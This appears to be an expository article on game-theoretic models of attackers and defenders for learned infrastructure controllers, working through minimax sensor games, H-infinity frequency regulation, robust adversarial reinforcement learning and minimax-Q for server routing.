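# Game models of attacker and defender for learned controllers of infrastructure

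## What a game between an attacker and a controller is

A controller reads measurements from a plant or a network and chooses actions for it. Most power stations and refineries have used fixed rules that engineers wrote, such as opening a valve by a set amount when a tank falls below a certain level. In recent years, researchers and a few companies have started to replace some of these rules with ones that a computer learns from data. A learned rule may respond badly to unexpected readings, and an attacker can supply such readings on purpose.

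Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is one way to design for this. The designer lists what the attacker could do, scores how bad each outcome is, treats the controller and attacker as two players, and computes the controller policy that does best against the attacker's strongest reply. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, based on what the player has observed. The game is called non-cooperative because each player pursues its own goal and the players cannot make binding agreements.

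### The loop and where an attacker can enter it

Most learned controllers for infrastructure come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward after each one and adjusts its policy to collect more. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) gives the standard formulation. At each time step the program observes the state s of the system and takes action a with probability π(a | s). The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the program receives a reward r. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A neural network usually stores the policy, because a real system has too many states for a table.

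*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann et al., 2026) describes such a controller on the heating network of a research factory in Germany. Every three minutes the controller reads the storage temperatures, the heat demand, the energy prices and the running state of the machines, then picks one of three settings for each of four devices: two units that produce heat and electricity together, a boiler and a storage tank. The researchers trained it on a simulation. On the real network it ran stably but performed much worse than in simulation. The old fixed rules remain in place and take over whenever the temperature in a buffer tank leaves a permitted band (45 to 85 °C during production).

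To see where an attacker fits in, it helps to write the loop as equations. Those of Huang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Games for Secure and Resilient Control System Design*, come, with some simplification, to this:

x′ = f(x, u, w; θ)

y = h(x, w; θ)

Here x is the physical state of the plant, x′ its rate of change, u the controller's action, w the ordinary disturbances, y the measurements, and θ the condition of the computers and communication lines, healthy or compromised. A learned controller computes its action from the measurements, u = π(y).

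In a false data injection, the attacker replaces true measurements with false ones before the controller reads them, so y becomes y + yᵃ, where the attacker chooses yᵃ. In a replay attack, the controller receives old measurements as if they were current. An attacker who tampers with commands alters u on its way to the valves and switches, while one who damages physical equipment, for instance by cutting a power line, changes f. Corrupting the training data makes the policy π itself bad, so the plant can go wrong even when every measurement and command during operation is genuine. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine government agencies from seven countries warn that attackers can get past safety measures by manipulating AI data, models and deployment software. In the heating network, for example, the fallback rules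 act on the buffer temperature, so a false reading of that temperature would presumably mislead both the fallback and the learned policy.

### Who uses learned controllers in 2026

Process plants have gone furthest in using learned controllers. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, adopted a reinforcement-learning controller in March 2023 after the controller had run a distillation column for almost a year, according to Yokogawa (2023), the automation company that developed the algorithm with a Japanese university. Several such controllers now work together to remove acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, acting on the process directly. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and in amine, the solvent that absorbs the gas. On 19 November 2026 the company began to sell a version of CENTUM, its plant control system, with AI functions as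 standard, according to its announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). One of those functions is reinforcement-learning process control, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news item.

Learned control of building cooling is at an earlier stage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers live experiments in two commercial buildings, where the learned controller recommended setpoints and handed control back when it had no safe action. The survey does not count Google's well-known data-centre cooling as a confirmed case, because no public primary source establishes that it used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

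Learned control of power grids is mostly still being tested. RTE, the French transmission operator, has run contests for it since 2019, but on a simulator. Deployment in real power systems "remains limited", according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026). *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has several co-authors from the New England grid operator, calls real-world use underexplored. *Reinforcement learning-based real-time control of a reversible pump turbine* (Tubeuf, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026) attributes slow adoption in safety-critical energy systems generally to difficulties with training, deployment and trust. So an attacker on a transmission grid today mostly faces human operators and conventional automation, whereas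 an attacker on a gas plant may already face a learned policy.

### Two sensors

A very small game is enough to introduce most of the ideas. Suppose a controller must rely on one of two sensors, A or B, and an attacker can falsify one of them. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. The controller's loss depends on the pair of choices:

| | Attacker falsifies A | Attacker falsifies B |
| --- | --- | --- |
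| Controller relies on A | 10 | 0 |
| Controller relies on B | 0 | 5 |

The two columns make up the attack set, which is the list or range of attacks available to the attacker in the model. We assume for now that the attacker gains exactly what the controller loses, which makes this a zero-sum game.

Always relying on A risks 10 and always relying on B risks 5, so B is the more cautious choice, but it is not stable. A best response is the policy that does best against a given, fixed opponent, and the attacker's best response to "always B" is to falsify B. The controller's best response is then to switch to A, the attacker's is to falsify A instead, and the controller's is to return to B. A Nash equilibrium, also called a saddle point in a zero-sum game, is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of fixed choices in this table is a Nash equilibrium.

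The controller can reduce its worst-case expected loss with a mixed strategy, a random choice with fixed probabilities. If it relies on A with probability p and on B otherwise, its expected loss is 10p when the attacker falsifies A and 5(1 − p) when the attacker falsifies B. With p = 1/2 these losses are 5 and 2.5, so the worst case is no better than always using B. With p = 1/3 both are 10/3, or about 3.33.

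A linear program, meaning a problem of minimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities, finds this number without guesswork. Let v be a ceiling on the expected loss, and push it as low as it will go:

minimise v

subject to 10p ≤ v, 5(1 − p) ≤ v, 0 ≤ p ≤ 1

The first inequality requires p to be at most v/10, and the second requires p to be at least 1 − v/5. Some p satisfies both only if 1 − v/5 ≤ v/10, which means v ≥ 10/3. At v = 10/3, the only possible p is 1/3. This is the minimax policy, the defender's policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all attacks the model allows. Larger tables work the same way, with one probability for each of the controller's options and one inequality for each attack. Each added attack adds an inequality, so a longer list of attacks can raise the smallest possible v or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

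The attacker can do the same calculation. If the attacker falsifies A with probability q, the expected loss is 10q when the controller relies on A and 5(1 − q) when it relies on B, and q = 1/3 makes both equal to 10/3. The attacker falsifies B twice as often as A because the controller relies on B more, even though a successful attack on A does double the damage. So the controller can keep the expected loss from exceeding 10/3, and the attacker can keep it from falling below 10/3. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, by which these two bounds are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options on each side, provided that both players may randomise.

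Without these provisos, the order of choosing can change the loss. Suppose the controller picks a number y between 0 and 1, the attacker picks a number x in the same range, the loss is (x − y)², and neither randomises. A controller that chooses second matches x and loses nothing. A controller that chooses first does best with y = 1/2, and loses 1/4 to the best attack. Randomising closes this gap, because an attacker who picks 0 or 1 by a coin toss forces an expected loss of at least 1/4 in either order, but some games with infinitely many options have a gap even with randomising. When a learned controller is a neural network, its possible weights form a continuous range and the loss is generally not convex in them, so von Neumann's theorem does not cover a search for the single best network. It does cover a random choice among a finite list of trained policies, set against a finite list of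 attacks.

### Order of play, knowledge and time

The loss depends on what each player knows when it chooses, as well as on the table. If the attacker can see which sensor the controller is using before choosing a target, randomising does not help, and the controller's best choice is B, with a loss of 5. If the controller finds out which sensor is false before it chooses, the loss is 0. The loss is 10/3 only when neither player knows the other's choice. The information structure of a game specifies what each player knows and observes, and when. Huang and colleagues say a game has complete information when all players know the whole set-up, including each other's objectives, and incomplete information otherwise.

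An attacker who knows the probability p but not the result of the draw gets no more than 10/3 against the minimax policy, so the controller could publish that policy. The game would then be a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other observes it and plays a best response. Committing to a mixed strategy gains the leader nothing in a finite zero-sum game, but it can gain a good deal in a general-sum game, where the players' goals differ without being exact opposites.

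Suppose the attacker is a thief stealing the product that sensor B meters. If the controller relies on a false reading, the thief gains 8 when it comes from B but only 2 when it comes from A. The controller's losses are 10 for A and 5 for B, as before. In the Nash equilibrium, the controller relies on A with probability 4/5, which makes the thief's expected gain the same from either sensor (2 × 4/5 = 8 × 1/5). The thief still falsifies A one time in three, and the controller's expected loss is 10/3 again. If the controller instead commits openly to relying on A 79 per cent of the time, the thief expects 2 × 0.79 = 1.58 from falsifying A and 8 × 0.21 = 1.68 from falsifying B, and so falsifies B. The controller's expected loss is then 5 × 0.21 = 1.05, less than a third of its loss without the commitment.

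A real plant also keeps running after each decision. A Markov game models this as reinforcement learning does, but with a second player, so the probabilities of the next state depend on the present state, the controller's action and the attacker's action. Each state has its own table, whose entries are the immediate loss plus the discounted loss expected from the state that follows. If trusting a false reading from A also damages a pump, which adds 5 to later losses, the 10 in the table becomes 15, the controller should rely on A only a quarter of the time, and the value of the game rises from 3.33 to 3.75. With only a few states, a computer can solve one small linear program per state and repeat until the values settle. A transmission grid has far too many states for that, so designers use learning algorithms for the game as well as for the controller.

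### Guarantee and prediction

Engineers and economists both compute equilibria, but often for different purposes. An engineer may want a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker's aims. In the two-sensor game, the policy p = 1/3 keeps the expected loss at or below 10/3 against the saboteur for whom the table was written, against the thief, and against a sensor that simply breaks. Control theorists have long relied on this kind of guarantee when they design a controller against a worst-case disturbance. Huang and colleagues describe how this design problem is set up as a game in which the disturbance maximises the cost, even though a real disturbance, such as a gust of wind, has no goals.

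The guarantee requires that the attack set contain the real attack, that the attacker cannot see the draw, and that the losses of 10 and 5 are right. If the attacker can in fact falsify both sensors at once, the policy p = 1/3 loses 10 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 = 20/3, twice the guaranteed ceiling. Had the designer included that attack, the linear program would have had a third inequality, 10p + 5(1 − p) ≤ v, and the solution would have been always to rely on B, with a ceiling of 5. The ceiling applies to the average over many draws, so the loss on any one day can still be 10.

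An equilibrium can also serve as a prediction of what the attacker will do, but this requires much stronger assumptions. The committed policy of 79 per cent loses 1.05 only if the opponent is a thief with those gains who has seen the policy and correctly compares 1.58 with 1.68. A saboteur who sees the same policy falsifies A, and the loss is 7.9. The Nash equilibrium of the thief game is also fragile because at p = 4/5 the thief does equally well from either sensor, and so has no reason to choose a probability of one third. That number comes from the controller's losses, which the thief may not know.

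Predicting the attacker can still help the defender. A defender who knows that the attacker will go for A can rely on B and lose nothing, while the minimax policy still loses 10/3 on average. But if the defender is wrong about the attacker, the defender loses 5. How much extra expected loss to accept for the minimax guarantee therefore depends on how well the defender knows the attacker, which has to be judged from evidence and can't be calculated from the game.

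Learned solutions may underestimate the worst case. The linear program checks every attack in the set, but adversarial training, where a controller trains against a simulated attacker, accounts only for the attacks that this attacker finds.

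## Regulating grid frequency against a worst-case disturbance

Frequency regulation is a good first case because a designer can solve its game exactly and check a learned solution against the result. An alternating-current grid runs close to a fixed frequency, 50 hertz in most of the world and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the difference comes from the kinetic energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When customers draw less, it rises. Large deviations can damage turbines and make protective equipment disconnect power stations, so operators continually adjust the generators' output, a process called load frequency control.

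*Reinforcement Learning-based Output Structured Feedback for Distributed Multi-Area Power System Frequency Control* (2022) describes the usual mathematical treatment, the linear-quadratic regulator. The grid's state changes linearly with the controller's action, and the controller minimises a sum of squares of frequency deviations, generator output, power flow between areas and control effort.

*Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (Wu, Zhu and Su, 2026) uses a small model of this kind with three state variables: the deviation in frequency, the deviation in the turbine's mechanical power, and the state of the governor, the device that sets how far the turbine's valve opens. The controller's signal acts on the governor, the governor drives the turbine, and the turbine drives the frequency. The disturbance w enters the frequency equation directly, like power added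 to or removed from the grid. It can represent a factory switching on, a cloud over a solar farm, or an attacker who controls large loads. The attacker can therefore affect the frequency faster than the controller, whose signal must first pass through the slower governor and turbine.

### The game and its solution

In the general form of the game, with x₊ for the state one time step later, the system and the cost of each step are

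x₊ = Ax + Bu + Cw

xᵀQx + uᵀRu − γ²wᵀw

The controller picks u to make the total cost small, and the attacker picks w to make it large. The matrices Q and R set how much deviations and control effort matter. The weight γ (unrelated to the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning) sets the attacker's penalty, which is γ² per unit of squared disturbance. Without this penalty, the attacker would increase w without limit, because the cost grows with the square of the deviation. *An Intelligent and Secure Control Approach for Nonlinear Systems under Attacks* (Zhong and Ni, 2021) justifies the penalty by noting that the limits of real instruments prevent an attacker from injecting arbitrarily large signals, so the attacker in the model seeks the most damage with the least energy.

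One state variable is enough to see how the solution works. Let x₊ = x + u + w, with a cost of x² + u² − γ²w² per step. Suppose that the total future cost from state x, when both sides play their best, is px² for some number p. Then p must satisfy

px² = min over u, max over w, of x² + u² − γ²w² + p(x + u + w)²

Setting the slope in u to zero gives u = −px₊, and setting the slope in w to zero gives w = px₊/γ². Substituting both into x₊ = x + u + w gives x₊ = x/(1 + p − p/γ²), and putting everything back into the cost leaves an equation for p alone:

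p = 1 + p/(1 + p − p/γ²)

This is the Riccati equation of the game. At γ² = 4 it reduces to 0.75p² − 0.75p − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is p ≈ 1.758. The controller plays u = −0.758x and the attacker plays w = 0.190x. If the frequency is one unit too high, the controller lowers it by 0.758, the attacker raises it by 0.190, and 0.431 of the deviation remains at the next step.

With many state variables, p becomes a matrix P, and the same reasoning gives a matrix equation. Wu and colleagues work in continuous time, where it reads

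0 = AᵀP + PA + Q − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + γ⁻²PCCᵀP

The R⁻¹ term is the amount by which the controller reduces the cost, and the γ⁻² term is the amount the attacker adds. As γ grows, the attacker's term approaches zero and the equation approaches that of the ordinary regulator. In the one-variable example, that regulator has p ≈ 1.618 and applies u ≈ −0.618x.

The following table compares the two controllers from a starting deviation of 1, each against the attacker's best response to it. That response is w = 0.190x against the game controller and w = 0.353x against the ordinary one.

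| | Under attack, attacker's charge deducted | Under attack, plant's cost alone | No attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game controller, u = −0.758x | 1.76 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| Ordinary controller, u = −0.618x | 1.92 | 3.01 | 1.62 |

Without an attack, the game controller's cost is about 3 per cent higher. Under attack, its cost is 8 per cent lower by the game's accounting, which subtracts the attacker's charge as if the grid received it as income. On the plant's cost alone, the saving is more than a third. By the game's accounting, an operator should prefer the game controller if the chance of an attack is above about one in four. On the plant's cost alone, a chance of one in twenty is enough.

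### The guarantee, and where it ends

The connection to control theory comes from starting the system at rest. With x = 0 the value of the game is zero, so no disturbance can bring the total above zero against the equilibrium controller. Written out, for every disturbance of finite energy,

sum of (x² + u²) ≤ γ² × sum of w²

When the plant starts at rest, the controller keeps the ratio of cost to disturbance energy at or below γ², whatever the source of the disturbance. The square root of the largest such ratio is called the H-infinity norm of the controlled system, and H-infinity control designs controllers to keep it small. If the plant starts in another state x, its cost is at most px² plus γ² times the energy of the attacker's disturbance.

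In the example, a steady push w produces the largest ratio against a controller u = −kx with k no greater than 1. The deviation settles at w/k and the control effort at w, so the cost per step is (1 + 1/k²)w². If k is above 1, the controller overcorrects, and a push that alternates in sign does more damage per unit of energy.

| γ² | Controller | Attacker | Cost in peace | Largest ratio of cost to disturbance energy |
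| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no attacker | −0.618x | none | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 10 | −0.667x | 0.067x | 1.63 | 3.25 |
| 4 | −0.758x | 0.190x | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 2.5 | −0.884x | 0.354x | 1.81 | 2.28 |
| close to 2 | close to −x | close to 0.5x | close to 2 | close to 2 |

The table stops at γ² = 2 because the saddle point disappears below that value. The terms in the attacker's payoff that contain w are −γ²w² + p(x + u + w)², so the coefficient of w² is p − γ². While γ² exceeds p, the payoff curve bends downwards, and its peak is the attacker's best push. Lowering γ² reduces the penalty on the attack and raises p, and at γ² = 2 the Riccati equation gives p = 2 as well. The curve is then flat against the controller u = −x, so every finite push gives the attacker the same payoff and there is no unique best response. The standard theory excludes this case because it requires γ² to be strictly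 greater than p. Below 2 the curve bends upwards, so the attacker can increase the payoff without limit by pushing harder, and no controller can prevent it. The threshold has the same meaning in larger systems, and Wu and colleagues call it γ*.

### Learning the equilibrium without a model

The Riccati equation needs A, B and C, which a grid operator may know only roughly. Q-learning avoids them. Let Q(x, u, w) be the cost of the present step plus the cost of best play from the next state onwards. In the example,

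Q(x, u, w) = x² + u² − 4w² + 1.758(x + u + w)²

Multiplied out, this expression has six coefficients. A learner that doesn't know the system can fit them to records, each containing a state, the two actions, the cost and the next state. It starts with Q = 0, adds the minimax value of its current Q at the next state to each recorded cost, refits the coefficients to these sums, and repeats. In the example, the estimates of p run 1, 1.571, 1.721, 1.751, 1.757. Setting the slopes of the fitted Q with respect to the two actions to zero then gives the two policies.

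Al-Tamimi, Lewis and Wang (2007), in *Model-Free H-Infinity Load-Frequency Controller Design for Power Systems*, applied this idea to a generator's frequency controller and proved that the procedure is equivalent to solving the game's Riccati equation step by step. Later work needed less data. Li, Xi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Q-learning design for H control of linear discrete-time systems*, based their learning method on a policy iteration that is Newton's method for the Riccati equation, which converges very quickly near the solution. *H∞ Optimal Control of Unknown Linear Discrete-Time Systems* reuses data recorded under one fixed policy to evaluate many others. It also removes the requirement in earlier methods that the disturbance be adjusted in a prescribed way during learning, which is impractical when the disturbance comes from the weather or an attacker.

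Wu and colleagues ran the most recent power-system test, simulating the three-variable model with γ = 5. They recorded eight seconds of operation in 32 intervals while feeding a mixture of sine waves into both the control signal and the disturbance. Starting from gains of zero, their algorithm reached the equilibrium in four rounds and matched the exact gains to about nine decimal places. It fits the two players' gains directly without estimating P, which removes more unknowns as the system grows. With 50 state variables, it fits 100 unknowns instead of 1,375.

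When Wu and colleagues removed the sine waves, the data no longer determined the gains. So the learner has to record the disturbance as well as the state, and the disturbance has to vary. An operator can meet both conditions in a commissioning test by injecting the disturbance itself, but not during an attack, because it does not know the attacker's signal. The method therefore computes the equilibrium from measurements taken before any attack. Wu and colleagues' test also gives little idea of how much protection the resulting controller offers. At γ² = 25 the disturbance is penalized so heavily that the equilibrium attacker adds only about 0.03 units of power per unit of frequency deviation, and they did not compare their controller with an ordinary regulator under attack.

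### Training against a learned attacker

Real generators do not behave linearly, so *Model-Free Load Frequency Control of Nonlinear Power Systems* (2024) trains a neural network to imitate them. For a nonlinear system, designers must replace the Riccati equation with a partial differential equation that they can rarely solve except for small systems. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) keeps the H-infinity game but does not solve it exactly. It trains two neural networks against each other in a zero-sum game, where one controls a simulated body and the other applies forces to selected points on it.

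The controller and the attacker take turns learning, starting with the controller, each for a number of rounds while the other's policy stays fixed. Both networks observe the full state. The designer chooses where the attacker may push and how hard. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong attacker can always stop the controller from doing its task.

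They tested the method on five simulated tasks, training 50 policies per task from different random starts. The tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to walking on two legs, and none involved a power system. With no disturbance at test time, adversarial training did better on average than ordinary training on the four harder tasks. When only the best policies were compared, it scored higher on two tasks (5,854 against 5,418 for the walker, 5,444 against 5,093 for a running robot), slightly lower on two, and the same on the pole. Adversarial training had a clearer advantage when the researchers changed the mass or friction of the body after training, which the attacker had never done. This supports the H-infinity idea that a modelling error acts like an extra force.

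Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, took the alternating scheme back to the linear-quadratic game, where the right answer is known, and found that it can make the system unstable. Their main example has one state variable:

x₊ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, with cost x² + u² − 2.0736w²

Left alone, the deviation grows 2.7-fold at each step. At equilibrium the controller plays u = 5.50x and the attacker w = −0.88x.

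Suppose that training starts with the controller u = 4.6x and no attack. The controller is stable, since the deviation shrinks to 0.63 of its size at each step. The attacker then begins to learn. When its policy reaches about w = −2.47x, the deviation stops shrinking, and each step adds 22.2x² to the controller's penalty but only 12.6x² to the attacker's. The attacker therefore has no incentive to stop, and it makes the system unstable. The starting controller's total penalty is finite without an attack but unbounded in the worst case.

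Starting from a better controller does not solve the problem. The controller u = 6.6x has a finite worst case, and the system remains stable when the attacker settles at w = 2.56x. The controller then learns while the attacker's policy is held fixed. The attacker incurs a penalty of about 13.6 per unit of x², which counts as a reward for the controller because the game is zero-sum. A deviation adds a penalty of only 1 per unit of x² for the controller, so the controller does best by letting the deviation persist. Training lowers its gain from 6.6, and the system becomes unstable at about 2.9. The controller has learned to exploit a fixed policy that a real attacker would change.

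Zhang and colleagues use a double loop to keep the controller from exploiting an outdated attacker. The attacker learns its full best response to the current controller, the controller takes one small step against that response, and the attacker learns again. They proved that if the first controller has a finite worst case, every later one does too, and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. The double loop cannot start from u = 4.6x, because the attacker has no finite best response to that controller. Zhang and colleagues therefore first adjust such a controller until its H-infinity norm is low enough to give it a finite worst case. After this adjustment, training from u = 4.6x, which had failed before, converged even when the two players took single steps in turn. The proof covers only linear systems. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial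 Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one reviewer called the paper great but noted that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice.

### Later repairs

Most later fixes for neural networks limit the attacker. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* notes that, when a system is hard to stabilise, learning a powerful attacker is easier than learning a stable controller, so it adds a stability constraint to the training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) begins with an attacker that acts partly at random and makes it more rational as the controller improves. *UACER* (2025) leaves the attacker unchanged and steadies the controller's estimates of future reward by combining several networks. Another option, covered under traffic routing, is to train against a population of opponents.

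Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, train the attacker to maximise the H-infinity ratio itself, which is the accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared disturbance. The attacker therefore gains from a larger disturbance only if the cost rises proportionally faster than the squared disturbance, and γ no longer needs tuning. On a simulated double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost at every force level tested, including one outside the training range. The advantage was smaller on the easier single pendulum. Lee and Lee state that the method carries no formal H-infinity guarantee, because it measures the ratio for the trained attacker rather than the worst possible one.

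*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an aggressive attacker keeps a simulated walker on the ground, where it learns little. The method therefore penalises the attacker for attacking when the walker is already close to falling. Training with this penalty gave higher and steadier returns than training without it, while encouraging the attacker to strike at those moments made training much worse. But the penalty means the game is no longer zero-sum, so its equilibrium no longer gives a worst-case guarantee. A grid operator would presumably care most about attacks that come when the system is already close to failure, which this method discourages during training.

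### What the players know, and who sets γ

The equilibrium controller does not need to know the attacker's policy, because its guarantee holds against any disturbance of finite energy, including nonlinear ones. It does need to see the true state. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of LQG Control under Adversarial Attack* (Li, Dán and Liu, 2020) studies a linear-quadratic game in which the attacker distorts the controller's observation instead of pushing the system. This game has no equilibrium in non-random policies if it has two or more stages and the attacker has any real freedom to rescale the observation. The results in this section therefore do not carry over to falsified measurements, which need a separate game (see "Controlling voltage when the measurements may be false").

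The order of moves matters less here than in the two-sensor game. When γ² is greater than p, the cost curves upwards in u and downwards in w, so the attacker gains nothing by seeing the controller's action first. Below that threshold the order does matter, because a controller that could measure each push before responding would keep the example's value finite for any γ² above 1. Neural-network training has no such curvature, and *LiRA* (2024), a method for robots, hides the controller's action from the attacker because an attacker that moves second can interfere with it too easily.

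The designer sets the penalty γ² as part of the model, and real attackers don't face it. The designer may be able to estimate how much disturbance an attacker could produce, for instance from the size of the loads within its reach, and then use the earlier bound to choose γ. From a starting deviation of 1, an attacker with total energy E can cause a plant cost of at most p + γ²E. With E = 0.1, this bound is lowest near γ² = 3, at about 2.12. If the estimate of E is wrong, the bound still holds for the true E, but a different γ would have given a lower one.

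### The charge of over-caution

Critics of worst-case design object that it sacrifices everyday performance to guard against events that may never happen. In the example, lowering γ² towards 2 raises the cost without an attack to nearly 2, almost a quarter more than the ordinary regulator's 1.62. The problem can be worse with neural networks. Lee and Lee report that an unregulated attacker often ruins performance under normal conditions. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods assume a well-tuned attack set, but an attacker with too much freedom may choose unrealistically hard cases.

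A moderate γ addresses much of this, as the 3 per cent premium at γ² = 4 suggests. The premium can also be worth accepting when no attacker exists. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses an equivalence between this game and the problem of a risk-averse controller that faces only random disturbances and weighs large losses more than proportionally. The equilibrium policy is optimal for that controller too, and the attacker is then only a mathematical device. Grid operators weigh a blackout more heavily than many small deviations that add up to the same loss, so some of what looks like excessive caution may accurately reflect their preferences.

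Another approach is to use the game controller only when an attack is suspected. Zhong and Ni run an ordinary optimal controller alongside a program that predicts the state, and switch to the game controller once the prediction error passes a threshold. Zhou, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2020), in *A Secure Control Learning Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, do the same for attacks on both sensors and commands, provided that the attacker corrupts fewer than half of the sensors. This avoids losing performance to caution when there is no attack, but the protection is only as good as the detector. Zhong and Ni can guarantee detection only for attacks whose accumulated effect is large enough to pass the threshold. An attacker who stays under it faces the ordinary controller, which in the one-variable example lets through 3.62 units of cost per unit of disturbance energy, compared with 2.74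 for the game controller.

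## Protecting a bank of servers with a defender that learns

The frequency game has an exact solution because its dynamics are linear and its costs quadratic. Few other infrastructure problems have this structure. A simple example of one that doesn't is a bank of parallel servers, each with its own queue. The servers may be toll lanes, production lines or machines that answer web requests, and a routing program sends each new job to the shortest queue. *Learning-Based Cost-Aware Defense of Parallel Server Systems against Malicious Attacks* (Zhan and Jin, 2025) studies an attacker who corrupts the routing and an operator who can protect it at a cost.

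### The routing game

Jobs arrive at random at an average rate λ, and server i completes them at an average rate μᵢ. The state x is the list of queue lengths. At each moment the attacker either attacks the routing (a = 1) or doesn't (a = 0), and the operator either protects it (b = 1) or doesn't (b = 0). If the attacker attacks and the operator does not protect, the next job joins the longest queue. Otherwise it joins the shortest. The operator's loss per unit of time is

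total number of jobs − c₁a + c₂b

where c₁ is the cost of attacking and c₂ the cost of protecting. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker's cost counts as a gain for the operator, like the penalty on disturbances in the frequency game. Both players see every queue, choose at the same moment and find out afterwards what the other did.

In the smaller of two simulated systems, 5 jobs arrive per unit of time, and the three servers can complete 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9. Without protection, a constant attack eventually sends every new job to one queue. Even the fastest server can complete only 4 per unit of time, so that queue grows without limit.

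Let D be λ times the extra future loss from putting a job in the longest queue instead of the shortest. Leaving out the terms that neither player can change, the loss in a given state is:

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker does not attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator protects | c₂ − c₁ | c₂ |
| Operator does not protect | D − c₁ | 0 |

If the damage D from an attack is below the cost of attacking, c₁, neither player acts. If D lies between c₁ and a larger cost of protection, c₂, the attacker attacks and the operator accepts the damage, because protection would cost more. If D exceeds both costs, both players randomise. The operator protects with probability 1 − c₁/D, which leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and the attacker attacks with probability c₂/D. Zhan and Jin set c₁ = 8 and c₂ = 6, so at D = 12 the operator would protect a third of the time and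 the attacker would attack half the time.

Xie, Wang and Jin (2023), in *Cost-aware Defense for Parallel Server Systems against Reliability and Security Failures*, had already proved that the equilibrium has these three zones when the servers are identical, and that a state moves towards the mixed zone as its queues become more uneven. They also show that the queues stay finite if the share of jobs that the attacker successfully misroutes is below μ/λ when only one queue has jobs in it. For two servers running at 80 per cent of capacity, this limit is 62.5 per cent.

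### One small game per state

The table contains D, and D depends on how both players will act later. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the recursion that resolves this circle. In present notation it reads

V(x) = val [ r(x, a, b) + γ Σ p(x′ | x, a, b) V(x′) ]

Here r is the immediate loss, p the probability of moving to state x′, γ the discount factor, and val the minimax value of the table in brackets, which has one entry for each pair of actions. The procedure starts from any guess at V, solves the table at every state by linear programming, uses the results as the new V, and repeats.

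A toy version with two states shows how this runs. A balanced bank loses 0 per step and an unbalanced one loses 10. Attacking and protecting each cost 3, and γ is 0.9. A correctly routed job keeps the bank balanced or restores its balance. A misrouted job keeps an unbalanced bank unbalanced, and tips a balanced one half of the time. Starting from V = 0 everywhere:

| Round | V, balanced | V, unbalanced | Chance of protecting, balanced | Chance of protecting, unbalanced |
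| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 12.00 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 12.99 | 0.394 | 0.697 |
| 4 | 3.04 | 13.96 | 0.389 | 0.694 |
| limit | 11.68 | 22.59 | 0.389 | 0.695 |

The policy is nearly final after four rounds because it depends only on the difference between the two values. The values themselves take about fifty rounds to come within 0.1 of the limit.

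The procedure always converges because each round multiplies the error by at most γ. If two guesses at V differ by at most e, the tables built from them differ by at most γe in any entry, and so do the values of those tables. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) uses this argument to show that the limit is unique and that each player has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. A designer can also use it to decide when to stop, because it bounds the remaining error, which in the toy game is at most nine times the last change. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) derives a similar error bound for a broader class of games. It measures errors relative to a weight that varies from state to state, a standard way to handle losses that have no upper limit.

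### Learning the values from play

Shapley's recursion needs the probabilities p. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, removed that requirement with an algorithm he called minimax-Q. It keeps a table Q(x, a, b) with an estimated loss for every state and pair of actions, and repeats four steps:

1. The controller observes the state x and draws an action from its current policy for x. With a small probability (0.2 in Littman's test) it picks an action at random instead, so that it keeps trying everything.
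2. It observes the attacker's action, the loss r and the next state x′.
3. It replaces Q(x, a, b) with (1 − α)Q(x, a, b) + α(r + γV(x′)), where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that falls over time.
4. It solves the small matrix game whose entries are the current Q values at x, and stores the resulting policy and value V(x).

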